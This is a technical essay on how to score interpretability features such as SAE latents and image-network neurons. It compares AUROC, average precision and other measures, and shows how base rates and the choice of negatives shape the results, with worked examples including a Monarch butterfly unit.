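The last row is not far-fetched, since even the Golden Gate Bridge was too rare for Anthropic's test of sensitivity.

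The odds that an "on" input contains the concept are the correct count divided by the wrong one, or π/(1 − π) × s/f. The feature above multiplies the base-rate odds, π/(1 − π), by 90. To reach 50% precision at a base rate of 0.01%, it would have to multiply them by about 10,000, which allows only nine false positives per 100,000 negatives. Confirming such a low rate takes a very large negative set. If a feature is off on all of 1,000 negatives, its true false positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, and its precision at this base rate could be between 3% and 100%.

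### Building the curve

The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, or recall, as the cutoff falls. The ten activations used earlier to build an ROC curve give these points:

| Activation passed | Concept present? | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 20% | 100% |
| 8 | Yes | 40% | 100% |
| 6 | Yes | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | No | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | Yes | 80% | 80% |
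| 2 | No | 80% | 67% |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 71% |
| 0.4 | No | 100% | 63% |
| 0.2 | No | 100% | 56% |
| 0 | No | 100% | 50% |

The precision-recall curve drops whenever the cutoff passes a negative and recovers a little when it passes a positive, whereas an ROC curve never falls. Average precision is the mean of the precisions at the positives. Here those are 100%, 100%, 100%, 80% and 71%, so the average precision is 0.90.

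If a feature is unrelated to the concept, its precision at every cutoff and its average precision are about equal to the base rate. Chance-level average precision is therefore 0.5 for this dataset but 0.09 for one with ten negatives per positive, as Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. Copying each of the five negatives 10 or 100 times shows how the base rate affects precision for a feature that is related to the concept.

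| Negatives per positive | Chance level | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

Subtracting the chance level doesn't make the rows comparable, since it leaves 0.40, 0.61 and 0.60. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tried subtracting it, dividing by it, and rescaling scores to run from chance to perfect. None of these removed the effect of the base rate for their simulated detectors, because that effect depends on the shape of each detector's curve. Average precisions from datasets with different base rates are therefore not comparable, even when the base rates are reported.

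*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) uses average precision to choose neurons. It ranks the 60 items of a personality questionnaire by each neuron's pre-activation and scores how well the ranking puts one trait's items first. Each of the five traits has 12 items, so chance is about 0.2 for all of them and the scores are comparable across traits. But we can learn little from these scores about ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is on for 9 of the 12 extraversion items and 4 of the other 48, a precision of 69%. If it were on at the same two rates for ordinary sentences, and one in 1,000 of those concerned extraversion, its precision would be 0.9%. The paper also takes the top 1,000 neurons for each trait, whatever their scores. With only 12 positives and several hundred thousand neurons to choose from, some of those neurons probably ranked the items well by luck.

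### Ties and software

Features that are often exactly zero also cause problems here. At a base rate of 1%, the latent that is on for 60% of positives and 1% of negatives has a precision of 38% when only nonzero values count as "on", and 1% when every zero counts too. Counting a random half of the zeros as "on" raises sensitivity to 80% with a precision of only 1.6%, whereas a straight line between the two original points would give about 19%. Average precision avoids this error by multiplying each rise in sensitivity by the precision at the end of that rise, which makes the curve a series of steps.

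Software does not always do this. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten tools on the output of one classifier, which gave only a yes-or-no label for whether each blood cell belonged to a certain type. The tools returned six different areas under the precision-recall curve, from 0.416 to 0.684. Tools that joined the curve's points with steps generally gave the lowest values, and those that used straight lines generally gave the highest. One tool left tied inputs in their original order, which is the mistake Agate made with SAE latents. Most of the tools agreed exactly on AUROC. A paper that reports an area under the precision-recall curve for a sparse feature therefore needs to name the method, especially since the Python library scikit-learn can compute the area with either steps or straight lines.

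### Testing the measures themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures by whether a neuron's score falls when its label gets worse. In their missing-labels test, they removed a concept's label from a random half of the inputs that had it, which imitates calling a dog neuron a "black dog" neuron. In the extra-labels test, they added the label to random other inputs until twice as many had it, which imitates calling it an "animal" neuron. They ran both tests on real units from eight vision and language set-ups, and on simulated neurons that perfectly matched concepts present in 0.01% to 49.9% of inputs. To pass, a measure's score had to fall by more than 0.001 in over 90% of cases on every test.

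Five measures passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union (the number of inputs that have the label and turn the neuron on, divided by the number that do either), and a measure the paper calls "AUPRC".

That last name is misleading, because the paper swaps more than precision and recall. Its "AUC" measures how well the label predicts whether the neuron is on. Under the definitions in its appendix, "Inverse AUC" is the usual AUROC, with the feature as the detector. Likewise, the "AUPRC" that passes is the swapped version, and "Inverse AUPRC" is the feature's own average precision. The table uses the usual names and gives the share of cases in which each score fell.

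| Measure of the feature as a detector | Name in the paper | Missing labels, real / simulated | Extra labels, real / simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Recall | 98.7% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Sensitivity | Precision | 45.7% / 0% | 99.8% / 100% |
| AUROC | Inverse AUC | 52.8% / 60% | 100% / 100% |
| Average precision | Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% / 100% | 95.6% / 89.5% |
| F1 | F1-score | 93.7% / 100% | 99.8% / 100% |
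| Correlation | Correlation | 99.4% / 100% | 99.9% / 100% |

AUROC fails the missing-labels test because of rare concepts. Suppose a feature is on for exactly the 1,000 inputs in a million that contain a concept, so its AUROC is 1. If 500 of those inputs are relabeled as negatives, the feature is still on for every remaining positive, so its true positive rate s is 1. It is also on for 500 of the 999,500 negatives, so its false positive rate f is 0.05%. The AUROC of an on/off feature is (1 + s − f)/2, so it falls only to 0.99975, while precision and average precision both fall from 100% to 50%.

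The same relabelling lowers AUROC by 0.17 when the concept is in half of all inputs, by 0.0025 when it is in 1%, and by 0.00025 when it is in 0.1%. Only the last of these falls is smaller than 0.001. AUROC passes at three of the five simulated frequencies, which gives the 60%.

So the verdict on AUROC depends partly on another cutoff, the minimum fall required. For one image classifier, Oikarinen and colleagues found that AUROC fell by at least 0.0001 in 78% of neurons, by at least 0.001 in 21%, and by at least 0.01 in 4%. They reply that a more lenient cutoff only moves the failure to rarer concepts, because the fall in AUROC shrinks towards zero as the concept gets rarer, while the fall in F1 stays at a third. That seems right, and SAE latents often represent very rare concepts.

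Average precision has its own failure, which the researchers class as borderline. If a concept is in half of all inputs, doubling the number of positive labels means nearly every input is labelled positive. The average precision expected by chance is then close to 1, so a feature that misses half of the inputs labelled positive still scores 0.999.

AUROC is still a valid measure of detection even though it fails the missing-labels test. A dog neuron detects black dogs in the sense that a random picture of a black dog nearly always activates it more than a random picture without one, since few pictures contain dogs of any colour. But labelling a neuron with a concept usually also implies that the concept accounts for what activates the neuron, and showing that also requires measuring precision.

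Some evaluations ask a model to generate inputs containing the concept and take the negatives from an ordinary dataset without checking them. A few of those negatives will contain the concept, and average precision would drop when the feature correctly activates on them. AUROC is less sensitive to a few high-scoring negatives, which Oikarinen and colleagues consider desirable in this case, though they would still not rely on it alone.

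For a rare concept and a feature that is only on or off, correlation is approximately the square root of precision times sensitivity. F1, cosine similarity and intersection over union also combine the two. These measures therefore all vary with the base rate, and a score from one population doesn't apply to another.

### Oversampling the strongest activations

Checking a label on every input takes a lot of work, so many researchers use top-and-random sampling, taking half their test inputs from those with the highest activations and half at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, correlation no longer passed the extra-labels test, because the score fell for only 60% of real units and in 44% of simulated cases.

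For a rare concept, nearly all the extra labels go to inputs on which the feature is off, and a random sample of 25 seldom includes one. If the extra labels cover 0.1% of inputs, the chance of drawing at least one is 2.5%. In the simulation, correlation fell 2.7% of the time at that frequency, and otherwise the sample looked exactly as it would with a perfect label. Correlation on such samples is therefore close to a measure of precision alone. The researchers think this explains why Huang, Geiger and colleagues found in 2023 that neuron labels with very high correlations on such samples could have fairly low F1 scores.

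Weighting each input by the share of the full dataset it represents corrects the bias but doesn't supply the missing information. Each of the 25 random inputs would represent about 4% of the data, so one extra positive label could change the result completely. Measuring a concept with a base rate of 0.1% takes thousands of random inputs, or a better way of choosing which inputs to check.

### Units whose concept is known

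Oikarinen and colleagues also used units with a known concept, mostly the output neurons of classifiers. They scored every pairing of a unit with a concept and checked whether the correct pairings ranked highest. Averaged over ten set-ups, correlation performed best, at 0.88 out of 1. F1 scored 0.81, AUROC 0.76, and the feature's own average precision only 0.69.

The results behind that last average vary widely. On an image classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, average precision scored 0.9999, the best of any measure, and AUROC scored 0.94. When the researchers added 400 broader categories, average precision's score fell to 0.11 and AUROC's to 0.81. This is probably because even an unrelated neuron gets an average precision of about 0.5 by chance on a category that covers half the images, so wrong pairings with broad categories can outrank correct pairings with narrow ones. Average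 precision's score fell less when a second model supplied the concept labels, from 0.92 to 0.67, and AUROC's fell by a similar amount, from 0.85 to 0.54.

Correlation's first place is encouraging but not decisive, since output neurons may differ from the hidden ones that researchers usually want to label. Cosine similarity came second, with 0.87, but its sensitivity to constant shifts in activation is a serious weakness. Adding 1 to every activation in one model cut cosine similarity's score from 0.90 to 0.04, although such a shift need not be meaningful. Correlation is unaffected because it subtracts the mean first.

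### The dispute over rare positives

Outside interpretability, many researchers believe that average precision is better than AUROC when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier use a simulated detector to argue for precision-recall curves. At one cutoff, it finds 500 of 1,000 positives and raises 160 false alarms if there are 1,000 negatives, or 1,600 if there are 10,000. Both cases are the same point on the ROC curve, but the share of flagged inputs that are correct falls from about three-quarters to about a quarter.

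Their real example compares programs that search a worm's genome for the genes of microRNAs, which are short regulatory molecules. The test set had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. A program called RNAmicro had a higher AUROC than one called MiRFinder (0.886 to 0.772), but MiRFinder had a larger area under the precision-recall curve (0.106 to 0.054). A biologist who can check only the top candidates should prefer MiRFinder, which could find about a quarter of the genes with a precision of about 25%.

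Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve hides nothing, because anyone can calculate precision from a point on it and the base rate. They also deny that the rarity of positives explains why the two areas show different gaps between models. On a task of predicting which parts of an antibody bind to their target, a leading model beat a simple baseline by 0.09 in average precision but only 0.02 in AUROC. Rebalancing the data did not change the AUROCs. The model's advantage was concentrated among the highest scores, and measuring the area under the ROC curve only up to a false positive rate of 10% raised the difference to 0.07.

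McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove what separates the two measures. Set the cutoff at each positive's activation in turn, and record the false positive rate f and the activation rate r over all inputs. Then

AUROC = 1 − mean of f

average precision = 1 − (1 − π) × mean of f/r

Dividing by r gives most weight to false alarms at strict cutoffs, where the feature is rarely on. In the ten activations, a negative at 4 ranks just above a positive at 3, and a negative at 2 just above a positive at 1. Swapping the order within either pair raises AUROC from 0.88 to 0.92. Swapping the higher pair raises average precision from 0.90 to 0.94, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.93.

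The choice between average precision and AUROC should therefore depend on whether mistakes among the strongest activations matter more than other mistakes, not on how rare the concept is. McDermott and colleagues recommend average precision for tasks such as choosing a few molecules for expensive tests, where false alarms are worse than misses. They recommend AUROC when misses are worse, as in cancer screening, or when nobody yet knows how people will use the detector. They found 424 papers claiming that average precision is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only works that don't make it.

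Average precision can also favour groups in which positives are common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positives. The simulation repeatedly tried random changes to a detector's scores and kept whichever gave the best average precision. This improved the detector for the 5% group and made it worse for the 1% group. If harmful requests were five times as common in chat as in coding sessions, choosing a "harmful request" feature by average precision could favour one that works well on chat and badly on code. The mathematical proof of this bias assumes that scores match true probabilities in the group where positives are rarer, which raw activations do not. The effect was also mild on real data.

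### Which curve to use

The ROC curve is the natural evidence that a feature detects a concept. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so a researcher can test the feature on equal numbers of examples with and without the concept and apply the result where the concept is rare. The precision-recall curve is the right evidence for a claim about what an active feature means in a particular body of text. Most labels on SAE latents are claims of this kind, and any monitor for rare events relies on one. The curve should come from text with the same base rate as the text the claim is about, or from an ROC curve converted to that base rate with the precision formula.

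Average precision is useful for comparing features on one concept and one dataset. For other purposes, a few points such as "at 60% sensitivity, precision is 38% if 1% of inputs contain the concept" are more informative, because readers can recalculate the precision for a different base rate if the false positive rate is also reported.

The conversion works only if the new negatives resemble the old ones. Richardson and colleagues enlarged their antibody test with negatives that scored below every positive. AUROC rose even though the model had not changed, and average precision stayed the same.

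## How the choice of negatives decides the score

A feature's false positive rate is defined only for a particular set of negatives. Specificity, precision, AUROC, average precision and d′ also depend on the negatives.

### Five kinds of negative

Suppose researchers say that a feature detects deceptive statements, meaning statements intended to mislead the reader. One positive example is a car's repair record showing a crash, followed by the owner's email telling a buyer that the car has never crashed. The researchers could choose several kinds of negative examples.

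| Kind of negative | Example | What the feature might detect instead and still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | A recipe or a football report | Any message from one person to another |
| Other categories | Threats, insults and complaints | The subject of deception |
| Topic-matched text | A novel about a con artist, or a news report on a fraud trial | Sales talk |
| Minimal pair | The same email after a repair record with no crash | Repair records that mention crashes |
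| Deliberately built hard negative | An honest email full of phrases like "trust me", written because the feature seemed to respond to them | Any cue that nobody thought to test |

Minimal pairs hold nearly everything constant, but they can still contain a regular, unintended difference, such as the mention of a crash. Deliberately built negatives can expose that kind of mistake because the researcher looks at what activates the feature before writing them. For the same reason, these negatives are a poor guide to how often the feature goes wrong on ordinary text.

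### Mixing easy and hard negatives

AUROC compares a random positive with a random negative. If a test set contains several kinds of negative, drawing one at random amounts to drawing a kind first and then an example of that kind. With the same positives throughout, this gives

AUROC = w₁ × AUROC₁ + w₂ × AUROC₂ + …

where w₁ is the share of negatives that are of the first kind, AUROC₁ is the score against that kind alone, and so on.

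Suppose the deception feature has an AUROC of 0.99 against random text and 0.65 against near-misses, such as novels about con artists. If 95% of the negatives are random text and 5% are near-misses, its overall AUROC is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.65, or about 0.97. With an even mix, it is 0.82. Readers of a paper that reported only the 0.97 would have no reason to suspect that the feature is poor at telling deception from near-misses.

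Near-misses can cause most of the false alarms even when they make up only 5% of the negatives and random texts make up the rest. Suppose that at some cutoff the feature is on for 0.1% of random texts and 40% of near-misses. Among 100,000 negatives, it would be wrongly on for 95 random texts and 2,000 near-misses.

Like AUROC, the false positive rate and specificity for a mix of negatives are weighted averages of their values for each kind. Average precision is not, because precision has false positives in its denominator, and neither is d′, because mixing two kinds of negative changes their standard deviation. AUROC therefore has a practical advantage over these two metrics, since a reader who knows the AUROC for each kind of negative can calculate it for any mix.

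### Features that seemed to detect reasoning

Researchers often look for features by contrasting two bodies of text, and what they find depends on every difference between them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examines a contrast that earlier studies had used to find "reasoning features". The positives came from two collections of answers with the reasoning written out, one for hard mathematics problems and one for general questions. The negatives came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. Besides whether they contain reasoning, the two sets differ in subject, tone and how often words such as "wait" and "let" appear.

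The candidates were the 100 SAE latents with the highest Cohen's d for each combination of model, layer and collection. The researchers inserted each candidate's most activating tokens into passages from the Pile in several ways, including putting three at the start, scattering them through the passage, and adding the words that usually came before them. Adding "wait" three times to a passage that contains no reasoning doesn't turn it into reasoning, so a feature that detects reasoning should hardly respond.

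In the main experiments, on three models, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded. A candidate counted as responding if it showed a statistically significant shift with a Cohen's d of at least 0.2, conventionally a small effect, under whichever insertion method worked best on that latent. Between 23% and 66% showed a large shift, of 0.8 or more. In two other models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, between 43% and 56% responded, and no more than 8% showed a large shift. So the evidence that candidates are mostly word detectors is good for some models and weak for others.

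The researchers next tested candidates that had not responded, up to 20 per combination and 248 in all. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro each latent's top tokens and some passages that strongly activated it, and asked it to guess what pattern the latent detects. Gemini then wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning passages to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it produced more than half of the latent's maximum activation on the original reasoning passages. A paraphrase counted as a miss if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find at least three false positives and three misses, and then gave a verdict.

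It classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, nor any of another 117 from three other models. Many of the features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of phrases like "We are given".

This is strong evidence that the original contrast cannot establish that a latent detects reasoning, but weaker evidence about how badly the latents perform. A few counterexamples found in a ten-round search show that errors exist, not how common they are, and most imperfect detectors would probably fail such a search. A useful comparison would be how many latents with uncontested labels, such as the Golden Gate Bridge latent, could pass it. Gemini also proposed the pattern, wrote the counterexamples and judged them, so some texts it considered free of reasoning may have contained it. The researchers point out that reasoning could be spread over many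 latents, or that one latent could respond to both a verbal cue and reasoning.

They also suggest why SAEs in particular might learn cues. In their simplified model, a reasoning passage consists of a fixed cue plus a part that varies between passages across many directions. A penalty on activation barely affects the cue, which needs only one latent, but it suppresses the varying part, which would need many weakly active ones.

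Using a threshold-free measure to choose the candidates didn't help. On one layer of Gemma-3-4B, inserted tokens affected 90 of the 100 latents chosen by Cohen's d, 95 of those chosen by AUROC, and 96 of those chosen by comparing activation rates. All three measures compared the same two bodies of text. The latents chosen by AUROC had an average score of 0.67, so they were mediocre detectors even against easy negatives.

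### Negatives in automated label scoring

In automated tests of SAE labels, the latent defines the positives and negatives instead of acting as the detector. Texts that activate the latent are positives, and texts that do not are negatives. The detector is a language model that reads the label and guesses which texts are which. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a label as a binary classifier.

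EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described a "detection" test in 2024 in which the judge sees short passages and predicts which activate the latent. For each latent, the test uses 50 activating passages, spread evenly over the range of activation strengths, and 20 random non-activating passages. This is better than testing only the strongest activations, but EleutherAI acknowledges that random negatives are "a weak signal for precision".

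EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", but whose label says only "the word 'stop'". Suppose the latent is active on 0.01% of passages, and 1% of passages contain the word. Only one in 100 passages that fit the label would activate the latent. In a test with 50 positives and 20 random negatives, the judge would correctly identify all the positives, and there is an 82% chance that none of the negatives would contain "stop". The label would therefore usually get a perfect score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) still uses random negatives to score detection, with ten per latent.

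In a second EleutherAI test, "fuzzing", the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place. EleutherAI made the negatives by marking randomly chosen wrong tokens in activating passages, so the judge couldn't rely on the topic. The judge failed almost completely on these negatives, and EleutherAI suspected the task was too hard. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with their labels, describes a fuzzing score whose negatives are random tokens in *non-activating* passages. The judge can then answer from the topic alone, so two fuzzing scores may not measure the same thing.

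Anthropic described two other tests in August 2024. Its "contrastive" test uses minimal pairs. Claude receives a concept from a long list, such as "a person deceiving another person", and writes two sentences that are as similar as possible except that only one involves the concept. If a latent is active on exactly one of the sentences, Claude looks at other texts that activate the latent and predicts which sentence activated it. Anthropic designed the test because latents often responded to only one of two prompts when their labels fitted both. For example, a "flower" latent activated on one kind of flower but not another.

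These are demanding negatives for testing a label, but the test provides little evidence of whether a latent detects deception. A latent that activated on both sentences of every deception pair would be useless for detecting deception, but the test would not show this because it leaves out pairs where both sentences activate the latent.

In Anthropic's "sort" test, Claude sees examples for two latents and judges which latent a new text is more likely to activate. SAEs contain clusters of closely related latents, and pairs from one cluster would be hard to tell apart. But Anthropic drew the pairs at random when it used the test to compare SAE designs, and two random latents usually have little in common.

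*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) tests latents without using labels. People see four texts that activate a latent and one "intruder" that activates other latents but not this one. They found the intruder 64% of the time, against 20% by chance. Requiring the intruder to activate other latents probably makes the task little harder than using random text, because in most of the SAEs tested every token activates 32 or more latents.

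Several researchers have proposed using negatives that are more similar to the activating examples. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose non-activating sentences this way and report that it exposes biases in existing methods. EleutherAI's software now has an option for choosing such negatives, described in its documentation, *Automated Interpretability*.

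In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) proposes taking negatives from texts that activate a latent's nearest neighbours, meaning the latents most often active on the same texts. A label that fits a latent and its neighbour equally well would then score about 0.5, however well it does on random text. McCann did not run this test, but it might matter because many latents share a label. In a public set of 722 latents with labels written by people, McCann found that 82% shared their label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". Some of this repetition is harmless, because those 101 come from two models and many layers, and each model can have its own latent for plural nouns.

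Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of closer negatives. One language model wrote the labels and another used them to predict which passages activate each latent. For randomly chosen latents from ordinary SAEs on eight models, the average AUROC fell for every model, from between 0.72 and 0.83 against random negatives to between 0.64 and 0.71 against passages that activated a similar latent.

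The choice of negatives also affected a comparison between two kinds of SAE. Delisle and Tan propose removing the direction along which a model's internal state varies most before training the SAE. For Qwen-2.5-7B, they compared labels for the 100 latents whose removal did the most damage in each kind of SAE. With random negatives, the new kind had an AUROC of 0.699 and the ordinary kind 0.586. With hard negatives, the new kind lost its advantage, and the scores were 0.621 and 0.625. When the two language models that wrote and judged the labels swapped roles, the new kind scored higher again on hard negatives, with 0.629 against 0.509. In the first comparison, the ordinary SAE scored higher with hard negatives than with random ones, so hard negatives aren't necessarily harder for every group of latents.

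### Spectrum bias

Medicine has had the same problem for decades. In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* why so many diagnostic tests had disappointed doctors after a promising start. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that doctors had hoped would reveal colon cancer. One reason for the disappointments was that the first studies often compared obviously sick patients with obviously healthy people. A test can separate those groups well and still fail in a clinic, where doctors need to distinguish early disease from other conditions with similar symptoms. Researchers now call this problem spectrum bias.

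Healthy volunteers correspond to random text, and patients with a similar disease correspond to near-misses. The choice of positives also affects the score, because a feature that detects blatant lies may miss subtle ones, just as a test that detects advanced cancer may miss early tumours. Generated positives are especially likely to be too narrow. EleutherAI notes that a model asked to write texts for a "stop" latent might always use "don't" and never "won't". The mixture formula also applies to positives, so a score on generated examples holds for the whole concept only if the feature does equally well on the kinds the generator left out.

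Ransohoff and Feinstein also warned that whoever establishes the true diagnosis should not know the test result. Gemini's verdicts on the reasoning latents did not meet that standard.

### How hard should negatives be?

Anyone who searches long enough can find negatives on which a feature does badly. At the extreme, keeping only the negatives with the highest activations would give almost any imperfect feature an AUROC near zero. Negatives that closely resemble positives also lead to disputes about labels. If a tenth of the examples labeled non-deceptive are really deceptive, a perfect detector of deception would have an AUROC of only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95.

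These are good reasons not to rely on one score for "hard negatives", but they don't justify going back to random text alone. It is better to report a score for each of several named sets, such as random text, fiction about deception and minimal pairs, along with a score for the mix that occurs in practice. Researchers should decide how to build each set before they look at the feature's activations on it. They can report counterexamples from a deliberate search separately, since these show how the feature fails but not how often.

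Separate scores also make it easier to choose between features. Suppose a second deception feature scores 0.93 against random text and 0.85 against near-misses, while the first scores 0.99 and 0.65. The first has the higher overall AUROC only if near-misses make up less than 23% of the negatives. To support a claim that a feature detects deception rather than the topic of deception, the score against near-misses matters most, however rare they are. For a monitor, the mix of negatives in real use matters more, and you can estimate it from a random sample of real inputs. If 50 of 1,000 sampled negatives were near-misses, their true share would probably be between 4% and 6%, which would put the first feature's overall AUROC at about 0.97.

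## Published neuron claims recounted with all their errors

Researchers called neurons in image networks "object detectors" years before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, and they usually justified the name with a result at a single cutoff. For one of these neurons, a supposed detector of Monarch butterflies, enough counts are now public to calculate its misses and false positives too.

### Three criteria for an object detector

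Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network trained only to name the type of scene in a photograph, such as a bedroom or an art gallery. Some of its neurons, or units, seemed to respond to beds, lamps or people, although nobody had labelled those objects during training. From about 200,000 images, the researchers took the 60 that activated a unit most strongly and showed online workers the relevant part of each one. A worker named the common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. The unit's precision was the share that did fit. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, which the researchers required before counting what a unit responds to.

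This is precision in the usual sense, but at a cutoff that only 0.03% of images exceed, so the test barely measures misses. If 5% of the images contained a lamp, there would be 10,000 of them, and the top 60 could include at most 0.6% of them. Zhou and colleagues partly made up for this with a second test, on images in which people had outlined the objects. They plotted precision-recall curves for some objects and reported average precision for every type of object they had found.

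*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with a large collection of images already labeled for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The method sets each unit's cutoff so that the unit is on at 0.5% of all image locations. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the area where the unit is on and the area that contains the concept have an intersection over union above 0.04.

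The passing score of 0.04 is low enough that a unit passes with precision and sensitivity of 8% each. It has to be low because the first cutoff limits the score. If a concept covers 5% of the image area and a unit is on for only 0.5%, the unit scores 0.10 even if it is on only where the concept appears. An unrelated unit would score below 0.005 on average, so 0.04 is good evidence of some relationship but weak evidence of detection. Bau and colleagues say that changing the 0.04 changes the number of detectors in every network but not which networks have more. This supports their comparisons between networks, but not the label on any one unit.

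Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used no cutoff. Their measure, class-conditional mean selectivity, starts from a unit's average activation on each class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the average over the other classes. If activations are never negative, the score runs from 0, when every class has the same average, to 1, when only one class activates the unit. A score of 0.9 means μ_max is 19 times μ_rest.

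A unit that is usually off can easily get a high score, because μ_rest is then close to zero. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) describe a unit that scores 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws. Among the 100 images that activated it most strongly, the most common class was orangutans, with 14. In one of their artificial cases, a unit that is active on only one image, from a class of 100, scores a perfect 1 although it misses 99% of the class. In another, a unit is highly active on everything but always slightly more active on one class. Its AUROC would be 1, but its selectivity score is 0.06.

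These flaws affect an argument about whether selective units matter. Morcos and colleagues found that deleting highly selective units from image networks did no more damage than deleting others. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalised selectivity during training and, in one network, cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy. This is good evidence that a network can do without selectivity as they measured it, but weaker evidence that it can do without detectors, since a unit can have an AUROC of 1 and almost no selectivity.

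### The Monarch butterfly unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues compared these measures on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). They recorded activations on the 721,536 photographs from the ImageNet collection that AlexNet classified correctly. To approximate Zhou and colleagues' precision test without human raters, they took the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly and calculated the share that belonged to a single ImageNet class. Of the 2,239 units they studied in one layer, 1,487 had a selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

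The main example is unit fc6.1199, from another layer. Monarch butterflies appear in 59 of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, so its precision is 0.98, and its selectivity is 0.92. It easily meets the 75% standard for a Monarch detector. But the full set of photographs includes 1,241 Monarchs, so its sensitivity at this cutoff is only 59/1,241, or 0.05.

Even a perfect detector would have a sensitivity of only 0.05, because with 60 images above the cutoff it could find at most 60 of the 1,241 Monarchs. The low sensitivity comes entirely from the decision to look at 60 images and isn't evidence against the unit.

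The published counts also allow a calculation at the other extreme, where any activation above zero is treated as "on". The unit's activation is exactly zero on 596,734 images, 72 of which are Monarchs.

| Cutoff | Monarchs on | Other images on | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 strongest images | 59 | 1 | 4.8% | 0.0001% | 98% |
| Above zero | 1,169 | 123,633 | 94% | 17% | 0.9% |

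The unit's separation score (sensitivity minus the false positive rate) peaks at 0.82, at a cutoff between these two. Gale and colleagues call this peak value "maximum informedness".

That number gives a lower limit on the AUROC. Let s be the sensitivity and f the false positive rate at the best cutoff. The area under the straight lines from the bottom left corner of the ROC plot to the point (f, s), and from there to the top right corner, is (1 + s − f)/2, which is 0.91. If the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as the cutoff falls, it lies on or above these lines, so the AUROC is at least about 0.91. The AUROC is also below about 0.96, because sensitivity never exceeds the false positive rate by more than 0.82 and the curve must pass through the point for the zero cutoff. Without assuming concavity, the counts are enough to show only that the AUROC is at least about 0.86.

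The paper also reports that over 99% of the images above the best cutoff are "false alarms". This figure is the share of active images that are not Monarchs, or one minus precision. It can't be the false positive rate, because if f were 0.99, s − f could be at most 0.01. Precision can be this low even with an AUROC above 0.9 because Monarchs make up only 0.17% of the photographs. With 580 other images for each Monarch, even a low false positive rate produces far more false positives than hits. On equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, the same unit with the cutoff at zero would have a precision of 85%.

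The 99% also seems slightly too high. Because 72 Monarchs have an activation of zero, sensitivity is at most 94.2% at any cutoff that excludes the zeros. For sensitivity minus the false positive rate to equal 0.82, the false positive rate can then be at most 12.2%, or about 87,900 images, compared with 1,169 Monarchs. At most 98.7% of the active images would then show something other than a Monarch. With the cutoff at zero the share is 99.1%, so perhaps the published figure describes that cutoff. The paper also gives over 99% for the unit with the highest informedness, another Monarch unit, which scored 0.91. Its false positive rate can be at most 9%, which limits the share to about 98%. These corrections are small, and an active unit still doesn't usually indicate a Monarch.

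The unit detects Monarchs in the sense that a random photograph of one usually activates it more than a random photograph of something else. Its strongest activations are excellent evidence of a Monarch. But if we know only that the unit is active, the chance that an ImageNet photograph shows a Monarch is below 1%.

It is also unclear what the unit responds to. Most of the 999 other classes look nothing like a Monarch, so a detector of orange-and-black patterns might produce much the same results. Leaving out photographs that AlexNet misclassified probably also makes the unit look more accurate, since some of them are likely to be Monarchs that barely activate it.

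Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers, but they admit that how selective a unit must be to count as one is "a terminological point". One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some cutoff, the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, which means sensitivity and precision both exceed 50%. The precision requirement depends on the base rate. With equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, fc6.1199 meets the standard at a cutoff of zero, but on the ImageNet photographs it could do so only at a cutoff with a false positive rate below about 0.2%.

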